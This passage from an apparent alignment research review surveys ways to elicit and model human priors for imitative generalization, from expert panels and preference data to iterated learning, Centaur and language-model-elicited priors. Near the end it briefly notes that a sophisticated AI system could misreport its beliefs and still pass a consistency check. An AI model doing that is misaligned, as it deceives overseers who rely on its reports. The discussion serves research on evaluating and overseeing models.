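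Nguyen and colleagues report a less strict measure of agreement. They repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and compared the commonsensicality scores from each, which had an average correlation of 0.60. The correlation fell short of 1 partly because each half had only about a dozen raters per statement. Larger groups would raise it by making the averages more stable, but the individual raters wouldn't agree any more than before.

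There is therefore no single human prior over everything a background model might contain. For plain physical facts, one person's judgement is a fair substitute for another's, and a small panel should be enough. For statements about society, morality or human nature, the answer depends much more on who is asked. Demographics have only a weak influence, so choosing one judge from each age group or political party would not reliably capture the range of views. A project would have to sample many people and then choose a formula for pooling their judgements.

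A project could adapt the question about other people by asking labellers how plausible most people would find a background model, instead of how plausible they find it themselves. The answers would be more uniform wherever labellers know what others think, but they would reflect beliefs about public opinion rather than the beliefs the scheme is supposed to use.

### Quick comparisons of AI answers

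AI developers already collect far more human judgements than repliCATS did, by making each one much simpler. A person reads two answers from language models and picks the better one, and developers use the choices to train or rank models. Barnes proposed a similar format for plausibility judgements.

The datasets vary widely in size. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset from 2025, has more than 40,000 comparisons, while Meta reported in 2023 that it had collected over 1.4 million for its Llama 2 models. Developers seldom publish what they pay. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert, who has trained such models, estimates that one human comparison costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars. The public ranking site LMArena instead relies on visitors, who talk to two randomly chosen models and vote for one.

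People can prefer an answer without believing it is true. Nguyen and colleagues compared the LMArena ratings of 24 language models, most of them now old, with how well each model's views matched those of ordinary people, and found no significant correlation (0.22). Existing preference data therefore cannot substitute for plausibility judgements, though the same method might still work for collecting them.

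### A budget for 100,000 judgements

The table assumes a project that needs plausibility judgements on 100,000 items, a number chosen only for illustration. At repliCATS's rate, four people spend half an hour on each item. At the preference-data rate, one person makes one comparison for a dollar, the low end of Lambert's range. The table also assumes that repliCATS participants earn $30 an hour instead of volunteering, that a quick comparison takes three minutes, and that a working year has 2,000 hours.

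| Method | Hours of work | Working years | Payments to judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| repliCATS, four people per item | 200,000 | 100 | $6 million |
| Quick comparison, one person | 5,000 | 2.5 | $100,000 |
| Quick comparison, four people | 20,000 | 10 | $400,000 |

A large AI company could afford six million dollars, but finding the people would be harder. At the pace of SCORE's first phase, which covered 3,000 claims in 18 months, 100,000 items would take 50 years. If the same 550 people did all the work, each would have to work about 364 hours, and the original arrangement left most such work unpaid. Finding people would not be a problem at the quick rate, since Whiting and Watts collected slightly more than 100,000 ratings from about 2,000 people. But having four people judge each item at ten dollars per comparison would cost $4 million, which would wipe out most of the saving.

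A repliCATS group produces a probability for one item, while a comparison only puts two items in order. If each background model has to appear in ten comparisons to get a usable score, 100,000 comparisons cover 20,000 models. repliCATS participants spent about ten minutes per claim just gathering information, so three minutes is not enough to read two background models of several pages each. Three minutes is realistic for comparing single sentences, or two models that differ in a line or two.

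No one has had people judge the same background models by both methods, so it is mostly unknown how much quality a project would lose by choosing the quick one. The nearest evidence comes from replication forecasts. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate judged 27 findings. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. The second figure is almost the same as repliCATS's 68%, though the claims were different. On the COVID-19 claims, where the comparison is more direct, the survey average did at least as well as the structured groups. So the measured loss of accuracy is small, and possibly zero.

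A quick comparison also leaves no range, no second estimate and no reasons, and these losses are more certain. In its first phase, repliCATS collected more than 46,000 written justifications, which can reveal that someone misread the question or judged how well a paper was written instead of whether its finding would hold. Discussion also seems to help people who know little about the task. In the COVID-19 study, beginners changed their probabilities by about 5 points more than experienced participants did, and they tended to move in the right direction on the claims with known outcomes. Quick comparisons would probably rely on similar beginners without giving them the discussion.

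A mixed budget could keep some of these benefits. Quick comparisons could select the 1,000 most important items for groups of four to judge. The group judgements would add 2,000 hours and $60,000. A surrogate trained on a sample of the quick comparisons could reduce the cost of that first stage.

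## Inferring priors from behaviour instead of asking for them

SCORE and the preference datasets asked people what they thought. Psychologists also infer priors by watching people learn or choose and calculating which prior would explain their answers. Nobody has to state a probability, which avoids some of the biases that come with percentages and odds. But the analyst has to assume something about how people turn beliefs into answers, and most doubts about these methods concern that assumption.

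### How a chain of guesses settles on a prior

In iterated learning, one person sees some data and infers a hypothesis. A computer generates new data from that hypothesis, the next person infers a hypothesis from the new data, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain conditions, the hypotheses people reach late in the chain follow their shared prior, whatever data the chain started with.

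Suppose there are two kinds of bag, "mostly red" with 70% red chips and "mostly blue" with 30% red chips. Everyone gives "mostly red" a prior of 0.8. Each person sees one chip and guesses which kind of bag it came from, and the computer draws the next person's chip from a bag of the kind just guessed. People sample their guesses from the posterior, so they say "mostly red" 90% of the time after a red chip and 63% of the time after a blue one.

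If the first person says "mostly blue", the second says "mostly red" with probability 0.71, the third with probability 0.79, and everyone from the fourth on with probability about 0.80. It stays there because when someone says "mostly red" 80% of the time, the next chip is red 62% of the time. People with this prior would expect a red chip equally often, so averaging their posteriors after a red chip and after a blue chip, weighted by how often each appears, gives 0.80 again.

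The chain can also run inside one person, whose answers determine their own later questions.

### Choices between two options

Markov chain Monte Carlo is a statistical method that samples from a distribution by taking random steps. At each step, a computer proposes a move from the current option to a new one and accepts or rejects it based on their relative probabilities. Over time, it visits each option in proportion to its probability. In 2007, Sanborn and Griffiths had people, instead of a computer, decide whether to accept each move. A person sees the current option next to a proposed one and picks one, which becomes the current option for the next trial.

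This works if people pick in proportion to probability. Suppose someone thinks Z is four times as probable as Z′ and picks it 80% of the time. The chain then moves to Z′ on 20% of the trials that start at Z and back to Z on 80% of those that start at Z′, so it spends four-fifths of its time at Z.

Barnes wanted to ask this question, and the method has the advantage that people spend most of their time on options they find plausible. But it has to assume a unit of scale, because pairwise choices don't determine one. A more decisive person with the same belief might pick Z 94% of the time, and the chain would record odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

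### Everyday quantities

*The Wisdom of Individuals* (Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish, 2009) is the best check of iterated learning on people. It tested 35 people at two universities, one in Australia and one in Louisiana, using chains of questions in which each person's answer was used to set their next question. A typical question gave a man's current age, such as 39, and asked how old he would be when he died. If the person said 75, the next question in that chain gave a random age up to 75. Each person answered 20 questions in each of eight chains, which covered subjects such as film takings, the length of poems and the reigns of pharaohs. Questions from different chains were mixed in random order, which made earlier answers harder to remember.

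Within four questions, the starting number no longer had a detectable effect on people's answers. Lewandowsky and colleagues compared the second half of each chain with real data for six of the quantities. The spread of answers closely matched a model in which people know the real distributions and sample from the posterior. The average r² was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit, and the lowest was 0.79, for film running times.

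Real data stand in here for people's beliefs. A close match is good evidence that the method works, since an error in the method would be unlikely to turn false beliefs into true ones. A mismatch is harder to interpret. The chain's distribution for pharaohs' reigns differed from the historical one, but earlier work had found that people overestimate those reigns, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt. The chain may therefore have accurately recovered a false belief, which is what imitative generalization would require.

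The experiment also answered an objection to earlier research, which had taken one prediction from each person. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, argued that the apparent knowledge might exist only in the group's combined answers. If each person remembered just two examples and answered with the smallest one that fitted, the combined answers would look much the same. But in a chain, such a person would soon repeat a single number for ever, and hardly anyone did. For film takings, 34 of the 35 people were still giving higher predictions for higher starting figures in the last ten questions.

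### Causes, curves and networks

Yeung and Griffiths (2015) used iterated learning to recover people's priors about causal strength. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes the task and repeats it with GPT-4, an older language model. Participants judge how strongly a protein switches on a gene. They see how many of 16 DNA fragments have the gene active without the protein, and how many of 16 with it. They then make two predictions for fresh samples of 100, which give the strength of the protein and the combined strength of all background causes. The computer uses those strengths to randomly generate the next data.

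The result is a joint distribution over two strengths, so it includes how they depend on each other. Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's distribution resembled the human one, but they could compare the two only by eye, from published pictures. They also tested whether the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's other causal judgements. The typical error was 0.19 for proteins that switch a gene on, against 0.21 with a flat prior, and 0.27 for proteins that switch it off, against 0.26. The recovered prior was therefore hardly more useful than a flat one, and this test didn't cover people's priors.

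In a 2007 experiment on the shapes of curves, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky started chains from falling lines, U-shaped curves and random points. Within eight generations, all of them had turned into rising straight lines.

Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) inferred people's priors without a chain in *The Human Kernel*. They showed people part of a curve, asked them to continue it, and treated each continuation as a sample from the posterior. They then searched for the kernel that made the continuations most probable. A kernel is a rule for how strongly a curve's values at two points depend on each other, so it works as a prior over curves. In a simulation with a known kernel, 20 continuations were enough to recover it, but one was not. Twenty people who continued a series of curves expected distant points to be more closely related than they were, even after several examples.

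The same work includes a task very close to a plausibility judgement. People saw five points and ranked seven curves, all consistent with the points, from best to worst explanation. Across 200 rankings of curves for four sets of points, the curve that scored best on a standard statistical criterion came first 37% of the time. People seldom chose curves that wiggled more than that one, but they disagreed about how much smoother the best curve should be. When 40 people continued a sawtooth pattern, their answers fell into three distinct groups. Wilson and colleagues grant that people do not really share one prior, but they pooled the answers to get enough data.

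*Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (Bravo-Hermsdorff, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments. Participants saw some of the links in a small network and drew in the rest. The links were friendships between pupils or colleagues, trails in a nature park, or borders between neighbourhoods. The next person received each completed drawing with a random part hidden. The analysis kept 1,219 people and almost 16,000 drawings. Participants believed they were earning points for matching real networks, though no real networks existed.

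People expected larger networks to have a smaller share of all possible links. They expected links to be spread evenly in networks of four or five points and concentrated around a few hubs in networks of six or more. These patterns were much the same for all four stories. Triangles, in which two points linked to a third are also linked to each other, were more common in the priors for friendships than in those for trails and borders. Bravo-Hermsdorff fitted the priors on 80% of the drawings and predicted the other 20%. Models that included larger patterns of links predicted a story's held-out drawings better when they had been fitted to the same kind of story. This shows that the priors capture something stable in people's answers, but a stable habit of drawing would produce the same result.

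### When the chain settles on something else

The proof by Griffiths and Kalish assumes that everyone has the same prior, samples from the posterior, and agrees with the experimenter about how hypotheses produce data. All three assumptions are doubtful for people.

In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues simulated chains of people with different priors. In one simulation, half the people weakly expected 67% of sentences in a new language to follow a grammatical rule, and the other half strongly expected only 9% to. The average expectation was 38%, but the chain settled at 27% because people with strong priors adapt less to what they see. In a more extreme case, 95% of people had no leaning and 5% were almost certain that every sentence followed the rule. The average expectation was about 52%, but the chain settled at nearly 80%.

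A project that passed background models from person to person would therefore unintentionally give most weight to its most dogmatic labellers. Keeping each chain within one person avoids this and lets the project choose a formula for pooling the separate priors, but the project then has to run a full chain for every person.

People may also pick the most probable answer instead of sampling. In the bag example, that answer is "mostly red" whichever colour the chip is, so people who always did this would say "mostly red" every time, and the recovered prior would be 1 instead of 0.8.

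*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows that a chain can even appear to reveal a prior when none was used. The study tested language models, not people. A model sees the result of ten coin tosses and predicts the number of heads in the next 100. Suppose it repeats the proportion it saw, so that six heads in ten becomes 60 in 100. A computer then simulates ten tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and the model predicts again. Over many rounds, the number of heads in ten tosses drifts at random until it reaches zero or ten, where it stays. An analyst would conclude that the model expects every coin to be completely biased, although it used no prior. Zhu and Griffiths had found this pattern in GPT-4 and taken it for a human-like prior.

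Cui and Yu propose starting the chain from different values. If the model samples, the starting value doesn't affect the chain's final distribution, but if it copies proportions, a chain that starts at six heads out of ten will end at all heads 60% of the time. Among models from 2024, GPT-4o mini behaved as if it were copying proportions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same distribution from every start. On a life-expectancy task like the one for people, the starting value didn't affect the final distribution for any model tested, so the way a model answers can depend on the task.

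People passed this test too, since their chains for everyday quantities started from five different numbers and converged. But passing is weaker evidence than failing. GPT-4o's chains ended at all heads from every starting point because the model avoided predicting zero heads, which probably doesn't reflect a belief about coins. And if people always gave their single best estimate of a lifespan, their chains would also converge regardless of the starting age, but would understate their uncertainty.

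The third condition concerns the likelihood. If the computer draws from bags that are 90% one colour while people assume 70%, the chain in the bag example settles at 0.84. If the bags are 70% one colour and people assume 90%, it settles at 0.69. Navarro and colleagues give a more everyday case in which jurors vote in turn and each sees the previous vote. After the same trial, all of them lean 60% towards the plaintiff, but they treat the vote they see as fresh evidence, and in the long run 67% of votes go to the plaintiff. An experimenter can tell people the right likelihood for bags of chips, but the likelihood in a background model is itself a conditional judgement, so there is no official version to tell them.

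### One person at a time

*PriorProbe* (Yan, Chater and Sanborn, 2026) addresses two of these problems by recovering each person's prior and likelihood separately. The hypotheses are seven emotions, including neutral, and the data are faces. On some trials, people see the name of an emotion and two computer-generated faces, and pick the face that fits better. On others, they see the face they picked and two emotion names, and pick the name that fits better. Both kinds of choice are steps in one Markov chain. A neural network trained to recognise expressions saves time by proposing only reasonably likely faces and names, and the analysis reweights the results to cancel the network's influence.

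Fifty-five people made 1,000 choices each, and their priors differed considerably. To check these priors, Yan and colleagues asked the same people to label 65 photographs that the network found ambiguous. The network alone predicted 23.9% of the labels, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Adding each person's own prior raised this to 37.1%, a larger gain than adding the group's average prior. Predictions improved for 49 of the 55 people.

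This is the best evidence so far that a chain can recover something specific to a person, but it is less clear that what it recovered was a belief. Someone who often says "sad" may think that sadness is common, or may default to that word when unsure. Because both parts of the experiment used the same seven words, either the belief or the habit would improve the predictions. The method also still assumes that people choose in proportion to probability.

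### Stated and inferred priors side by side

Very few studies have both inferred people's priors from their behaviour and asked for them directly. Yan and colleagues reject direct questions about base rates, arguing that the answers are incoherent and biased, but they did not ask their own participants any such questions.

Shortly before the 2016 Australian election, Navarro and colleagues asked 80 people for their priors directly, by having them divide 100% among four possible prime ministers. Another 320 people named a winner after a well-informed but tipsy friend had suggested one of the four at random. Two of the four were retired politicians who were not standing, as most Australians would know. The table gives the probabilities stated by the first group.

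| | Malcolm Turnbull | Bill Shorten | The two retired politicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australians | 47% | 35% | 18% |
| Americans | 28% | 21% | 52% |

Stated and inferred priors roughly agree. The Americans' nearly even split suggests that they had little idea, and 60% of them took the friend's advice, while the Australians mostly ignored it. But 58% of the Australians chose Turnbull, whose stated probability was 47%. If they had been sampling from a posterior, random advice should have left that share at 47% or slightly lower. They may have been picking the likeliest winner, or partition dependence may have made the stated figures too even, since 18% is a lot to give two men who were not candidates. The groups were small and contained different people, so chance could also explain part of the gap. When Navarro and colleagues assembled chains from the recorded choices and mixed the two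 nationalities, the group with the stronger views again had a disproportionate influence.

Howe and colleagues' experiments with bags of chips are the other comparison, and there the two kinds of prior often disagreed outright.

Neither study shows whether stated or inferred priors are closer to what people believe. One argument for using inferred priors in imitative generalization is that people generalize with them. But people can look at a stated prior and correct it, while an inferred prior may include habits they would disown, such as assuming that pharaohs lived as long as people do today.

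### From seven emotions to a page of text

The experiments varied widely in how much they asked of each person.

| Study | Hypotheses | People | Answers per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewandowsky and colleagues | Single numbers | 35 | 160 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Continuations of a curve | 10–40 per set | 2–6 |
| Bravo-Hermsdorff | Networks of 4 to 15 points | 1,219 | Up to 16 |
| Yan and colleagues | Seven emotions | 55 | 1,000 |

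Inferring one person's prior over seven emotions took an hour and a half and cost about £13.50 at the £9 an hour that Yan and colleagues paid. They suggest reserving the method for critical decisions.

The network experiment shows most clearly how difficulty grows with size. Four points have 6 possible links, which can form 11 different networks. Eight points have 28 links and 12,346 networks, and ten points have 45 links and about 12 million. Participants seemed to lose concentration at ten points, and several of the priors fitted to these larger networks put nearly all the probability on every point being linked to every other. The main results therefore stop at eight points, or 28 yes-or-no statements, after roughly 900 hours of participants' time.

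Even that figure depended on two simplifications. First, the points had meaningless names, so Bravo-Hermsdorff could treat them as interchangeable, which cuts 268 million labelled networks to 12,346. The statements in a background model are not interchangeable. Second, the analysis assumed that a network's probability depends only on how often patterns of up to six links occur in it. This resembles Irving's n-way assumption, but networks this small cannot show whether such an assumption would hold for a thousand statements.

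Chains also converge more slowly when a prior has several separate peaks. If every link in a network is independent, the chain's distance from the prior shrinks by a factor of 2.7 about every 1.4 rounds when each round hides half the links, and every 9.5 rounds when each hides a tenth. For priors with two distant peaks, Bravo-Hermsdorff calculated that convergence can take many orders of magnitude longer. Priors over rival theories are likely to have distant peaks. If people find two complete accounts of inflation plausible and every mixture of them absurd, a chain that changes one sentence at a time will hardly ever cross from one to the other, and we would learn little from it about which account people favour.

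One remedy is to fit a prior to every pair of question and answer, including those from before the chain settles. Bravo-Hermsdorff took this approach, and in simulations it recovered the true prior more accurately from the same amount of data. The method also works without chains, so an experimenter could choose the most informative questions directly. But it depends more heavily on the assumption that people sample from a shared posterior.

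Rare hypotheses are as much of a problem here as with direct questions, because a chain would reach the snow description of a husky only about once in 5,000 steps.

No study appears to have recovered a prior over long verbal hypotheses like Z. Iterated learning would require each person to write a whole background model after looking at some data. It would be more realistic to have people choose between two texts, with a language model proposing the revisions. At three minutes a choice, 1,000 choices would take one person 50 hours and cover at most about 1,000 versions of the text. People would also see only the versions the language model proposed. Reweighting can correct for texts it proposes too often, but not for those it never proposes, so some of the network's bias would return. A more manageable first experiment would use one-sentence hypotheses, like the two descriptions of a husky,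 and also ask the same people to state the ratios directly.

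## Models that stand in for human judges

A search for Z* might visit millions of background models, far more than people can judge, so imitative generalization relies on surrogates trained on a sample of human judgements. Nobody appears to have built a surrogate for plausibility judgements about background models, but researchers have fitted models to other human judgements at scale. Other researchers collect no human judgements and instead elicit probabilities from a general language model.

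A language model that stands in for human judges should be tested on whether it agrees with people, even where people are wrong. Most tests of language models as experts measure whether their answers agree with the facts, so they don't measure how well a model can stand in for people.

### Fitting a network to judgements of similarity

The most encouraging surrogate so far predicts which pictures people find alike. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, started from an existing dataset in which 12,340 people had picked the odd one out of three pictures, drawn from pictures of 1,854 objects. Their 4.7 million answers cover less than half a percent of the roughly one billion possible trios of objects.

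A vision network turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and comparing two lists measures how similar the pictures are. Muttenthaler and colleagues took a network already trained on other data, left it unchanged, and learned only a linear transformation of its lists, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. They chose the weights so that the resulting similarities would reproduce people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures, including how divided people were likely to be. On trios held back from training, this "teacher" picked the same odd one out as people 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33%, and people disagree often enough that no model could do better than about 67%.

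The teacher then labelled 10 million new trios from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, and the team trained other vision networks to reproduce the labels. Training on more than 10 million labels brought no further improvement.

These networks did well on new questions. The team collected fresh human judgements on trios of very different things and on trios from within one category. For trios of very different things, the networks matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time before the extra training and 66% to 69% afterwards. Individual participants agreed with one another only 62% of the time. For trios from one category, most networks improved from between 46% and 58% to around 60%. The networks' uncertainty also became more closely related to how long people took to answer. For trios of very different things, the correlation between the two rose from below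 0.2 to about 0.5.

After the training, one network placed lizards close to other animals. It had previously placed them close to plants and fruit because the pictures shared textures, colours or backgrounds. The training also raised every network's accuracy on tests where the new pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures. These tests pose a milder version of the problem with huskies on snow, and a sample of human judgements helped to solve it.

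Judging whether photographs are similar is much simpler than judging whether a theory is plausible, though, and each of the dataset's 381 answers per person took only a glance. Muttenthaler and colleagues also warn that judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and they would prefer a system that learns from people without copying their mistakes, which imitative generalization can't easily do. Few people in AI safety work on this. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of the field, lists the paper under an agenda with an estimated four full-time researchers.

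### Centaur and its critics

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover a much wider range of behaviour. They collected 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people had made 10.7 million choices, and wrote each experiment out in ordinary English. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict each participant's next choice, and called the result Centaur. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and added 0.15% as many new ones.

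The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model gave to the option a person chose. The "task model" is one that psychologists had written for that kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the training | Task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
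| Logic questions, a new subject | 19% | 15% | – |

By this measure, Centaur still performed well outside its training data, although its predictions on the new subject were far from certain. In every test, Centaur was given all of a participant's earlier choices and predicted the next one. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) object to this measure in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, because people often repeat themselves, so a model that merely repeats the last choice can do well. If that model has to play a whole game alone, it makes the same choice every time.

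They therefore had Centaur play alone. In one game, the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never switched. In another, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had also run this game and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored to a similar degree, so how closely Centaur matches people depends partly on which behaviour is compared. The third was a card-sorting test outside Centaur's training data, in which the rule changes without warning. A model written for that test predicted people's choices better than Centaur did, and Centaur made many more mistakes than people when it played alone.

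Playing alone is closer to what imitative generalization requires, because when a search reaches a new kind of background model, the surrogate has no earlier human answers about it to continue from.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses its instructions. On four tasks where it predicts people especially well, they deleted the task description or replaced it with an instruction to always answer "J". On all four, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the task models did. With only the sequence of choices left, it still outperformed them on two. *Centaur: A model without a theory* similarly objects that Centaur behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions.

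Centaur did best with the real instructions in Liu and Ding's tests, so it made some use of them. Anyone who could see that a participant was not pressing J every time would also be right to disregard the instruction to do so. Still, the result is a serious warning about conditional judgements. The surrogate f has to predict how the probability of an answer changes with the background model. If it gets most of its accuracy from patterns in the answers and little from reading Z, it will give nearly the same score to every background model, and the data will hardly affect the search.

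### Training a chosen prior into a network

If people's prior were known, a project might be able to give it to a network directly and skip the search. McCoy and Griffiths tried this with an artificial prior in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; final version 2025). The hypotheses in that prior are formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as "one or more copies of AB".

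1. A formula gives each language a prior probability, which is higher for rules with fewer parts.
2. A computer draws a language at random from this prior, and then draws strings from the language.
3. A copy of the network trains on some of the strings and takes a test on others.
4. The procedure adjusts the original network's starting parameters so that a new copy would do better on the test, and repeats with another language.

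After 25,000 rounds, the network starts from a point that suits the languages the prior favours. McCoy and Griffiths tested it on 56 languages left out of this process. It needed about as many examples as a program that does explicit Bayesian updating, and about a tenth as many as an ordinary network. The method worked less well on transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

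*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network has a good starting point but no prior, because a prior would influence everything the network learns afterwards, whereas here the later training only reduces errors on the data. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped that training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to 55 passes, the network fitted its examples more closely but became worse at predicting new strings, especially in languages that allow many different strings.

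They also found that the original test covered only the 25 most common strings in each language. In one language, each string is some number of A's followed by the same number of B's. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 A's, the network had a perfect score on the original test. But it predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38 A's, and after that it predicted the end too early. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45, whereas a learner that had found the rule would have no limit.

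The method therefore worked on new languages of the same sort but not on much longer strings. It could in principle work with a human prior, because it only needs samples from a distribution, and the chains of choices that psychologists use produce such samples. At three minutes a choice, 25,000 samples would take 1,250 hours, and probably several times that, because neighbouring steps in a chain resemble each other. Even then, the network would only start with the human prior, and further training could gradually erase it.

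### A panel of experts played by one language model

Asking a language model for its own probabilities is far easier than any of this. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) automated the Delphi method. A single language model plays five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each expert gives an estimate, a range and a written rationale. The model also plays the mediator, who summarizes the answers and returns them to the experts for another round.

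Lorenz and Fritz checked accuracy on three tests in which AI agents try to find or exploit security flaws. The panel saw the results of all agents except one and estimated the missing success rate in a single round. Estimates from the two strongest models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the real figures at 0.91 to 0.98. They were typically off by about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for always guessing the average. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and tests, the correlations fell to between −0.40 and 0.30, so the accuracy came mainly from prior knowledge of what the named systems could do. The panel's ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test.

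They also repeated three studies of human experts. In one, experts had estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with AI help. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one group of human experts by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by almost 17. In another, on melting ice sheets, both language models estimated that sea level would rise about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human experts' median of 120 mm.

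When a panel's estimates of ransom payments were far too low, the written reasons showed that most of the simulated experts had misread an ambiguous question. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. A project could use language models this way to find badly worded questions before any person sees them.

However, the five expert personas added less variety to the estimates than the choice of language model did. In the first round, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 points, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After the experts had read the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between language models fell only to 4.4.

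### Narrow ranges and shared errors

Language models are even more overconfident than most human experts when they state ranges. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. The ranges the models gave as 95% certain contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time. For people, the figure was as low as 65% in the studies O'Hagan reviewed.

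Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 10% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently improve its results. On a set of American health questions, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40%, apparently because the models defaulted to low figures when uncertain.

Conformal prediction corrected most of the overconfidence. It uses questions with known answers to measure how far the truth lies from the model's estimates, relative to the width of the model's ranges. It then widens the ranges for new questions by the factor that would have captured 95% of the known answers. This works only if the new questions resemble the ones with known answers, but a search for Z* keeps producing new kinds of hypotheses whose answers nobody knows.

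Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested whether language models' priors improve real predictions. They used regression, which predicts an outcome, such as the price of a house, from a weighted sum of features, such as its age and floor area. With only 20 data points, the weights are very uncertain, so a good prior should help. They gave models from Anthropic and Google a description of each feature and asked for a best guess and an uncertainty for its weight. They then compared the results with those from standard priors, which assume every weight is probably near zero.

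The language models' priors clearly helped on one of four main datasets, New York housing data from after the models' training, where they reduced the typical error by 5.8%. They helped slightly on two more and increased the average error on the fourth, largely because of a few extreme cases. On 18 further problems, they helped on six and hurt on four. When Zou and Liu removed the feature names, the model from Anthropic always returned the same prior centred on zero, so the information in its earlier priors had come from the names.

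Repeating the question did not help either, as the average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. The errors had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers, rewordings and the two companies' models. Averaging twenty people's answers would reduce the typical error by 78% if their errors were independent, but by only about 2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.95. A logarithmic pool that adds up the answers as independent evidence would produce an extremely confident estimate that is no more accurate.

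Much of the error the models shared came from giving the effect of each feature by itself instead of its effect with the others held fixed. For example, homes with more bedrooms generally cost more, but among homes with the same floor area, an extra bedroom may add nothing to the price. People might well make the same mistake, though Zou and Liu did not test them.

Their safest method mixed the language model's prior with a standard one, weighting each according to the data. On the additional problems, it was never more than 7.5% worse than the better alternative. This won't work in the cases imitative generalization was designed for, because there the data can't show which prior to trust.

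### Whether stated beliefs match choices

A language model's stated probability may also omit some of what the model has inferred. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised a test for this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. In one conversation, a model is given information about a patient and states the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, it is given the same information and decides whether to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. If the stated probability reflects everything relevant that the model has inferred, knowing the decision as well as the probability should not improve predictions of whether the patient has the disease.

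Yamin and colleagues tested four language model versions on four medical tasks, and in all sixteen combinations the decision carried additional information, though usually only a little. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the disease by an average of about 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. In most cases, the models' decisions also shifted in a consistent direction as their stated probabilities rose. But those probabilities were often incoherent, because the overall risk they gave for a patient did not equal the weighted average of the risks they gave under each possible result of a further test.

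The method is also interesting for human judges because it can show that a stated probability doesn't match what someone believes, without measuring that belief independently. People are harder to test than models, since stating a probability can influence their next decision and researchers can't make them forget it. The test also requires cases with known outcomes, so it would work for questions from D but not for whole background models. Passing it proves little about honesty because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a sufficiently sophisticated system could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

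### Why an accurate prior need not be human

Passing all these tests would show that a language model's probabilities are accurate, well calibrated and consistent with its choices, but not that they match people's. In the experiments with everyday quantities, people overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. A language model that gave the correct figures would be a worse surrogate for those people because it would not reproduce their error.

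Accuracy can only be measured on questions with known answers, and the original worry was about systems that do equally well on those questions but differ on the rest. Measured accuracy therefore can't establish that a model's prior is better than ours on the remaining questions, which would be a reason not to copy ours. A correlation of 0.97 on security tests is compatible with a prior about human motives or the distant future that no person would accept. The ice-sheet results suggest this problem, because the panels came closest to human experts on near-term estimates and moved away from them, and from each other, on distant ones. The two language models' median estimates for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6.

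A better argument for using language models is that they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have picked up people's beliefs as well as facts. This is plausible, and it probably explains why Centaur needed only a little extra training to predict people well. But people write about surprising or disputed things more often than obvious ones, and companies train the models further after they have learned from this writing. The only way to establish whether the resulting model still resembles a human prior is to compare it with human judgements, which researchers would still have to collect.

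### How the network's bias returns

A surrogate trained on human judgements has the right target, but it is itself a neural network, so using it is circular. Human judgements determine its predictions for background models like those people have judged. Many rules would fit those judgements equally well but yield different predictions for unfamiliar background models. The rule the surrogate learns depends on its own inductive bias, which the scheme was supposed to replace.

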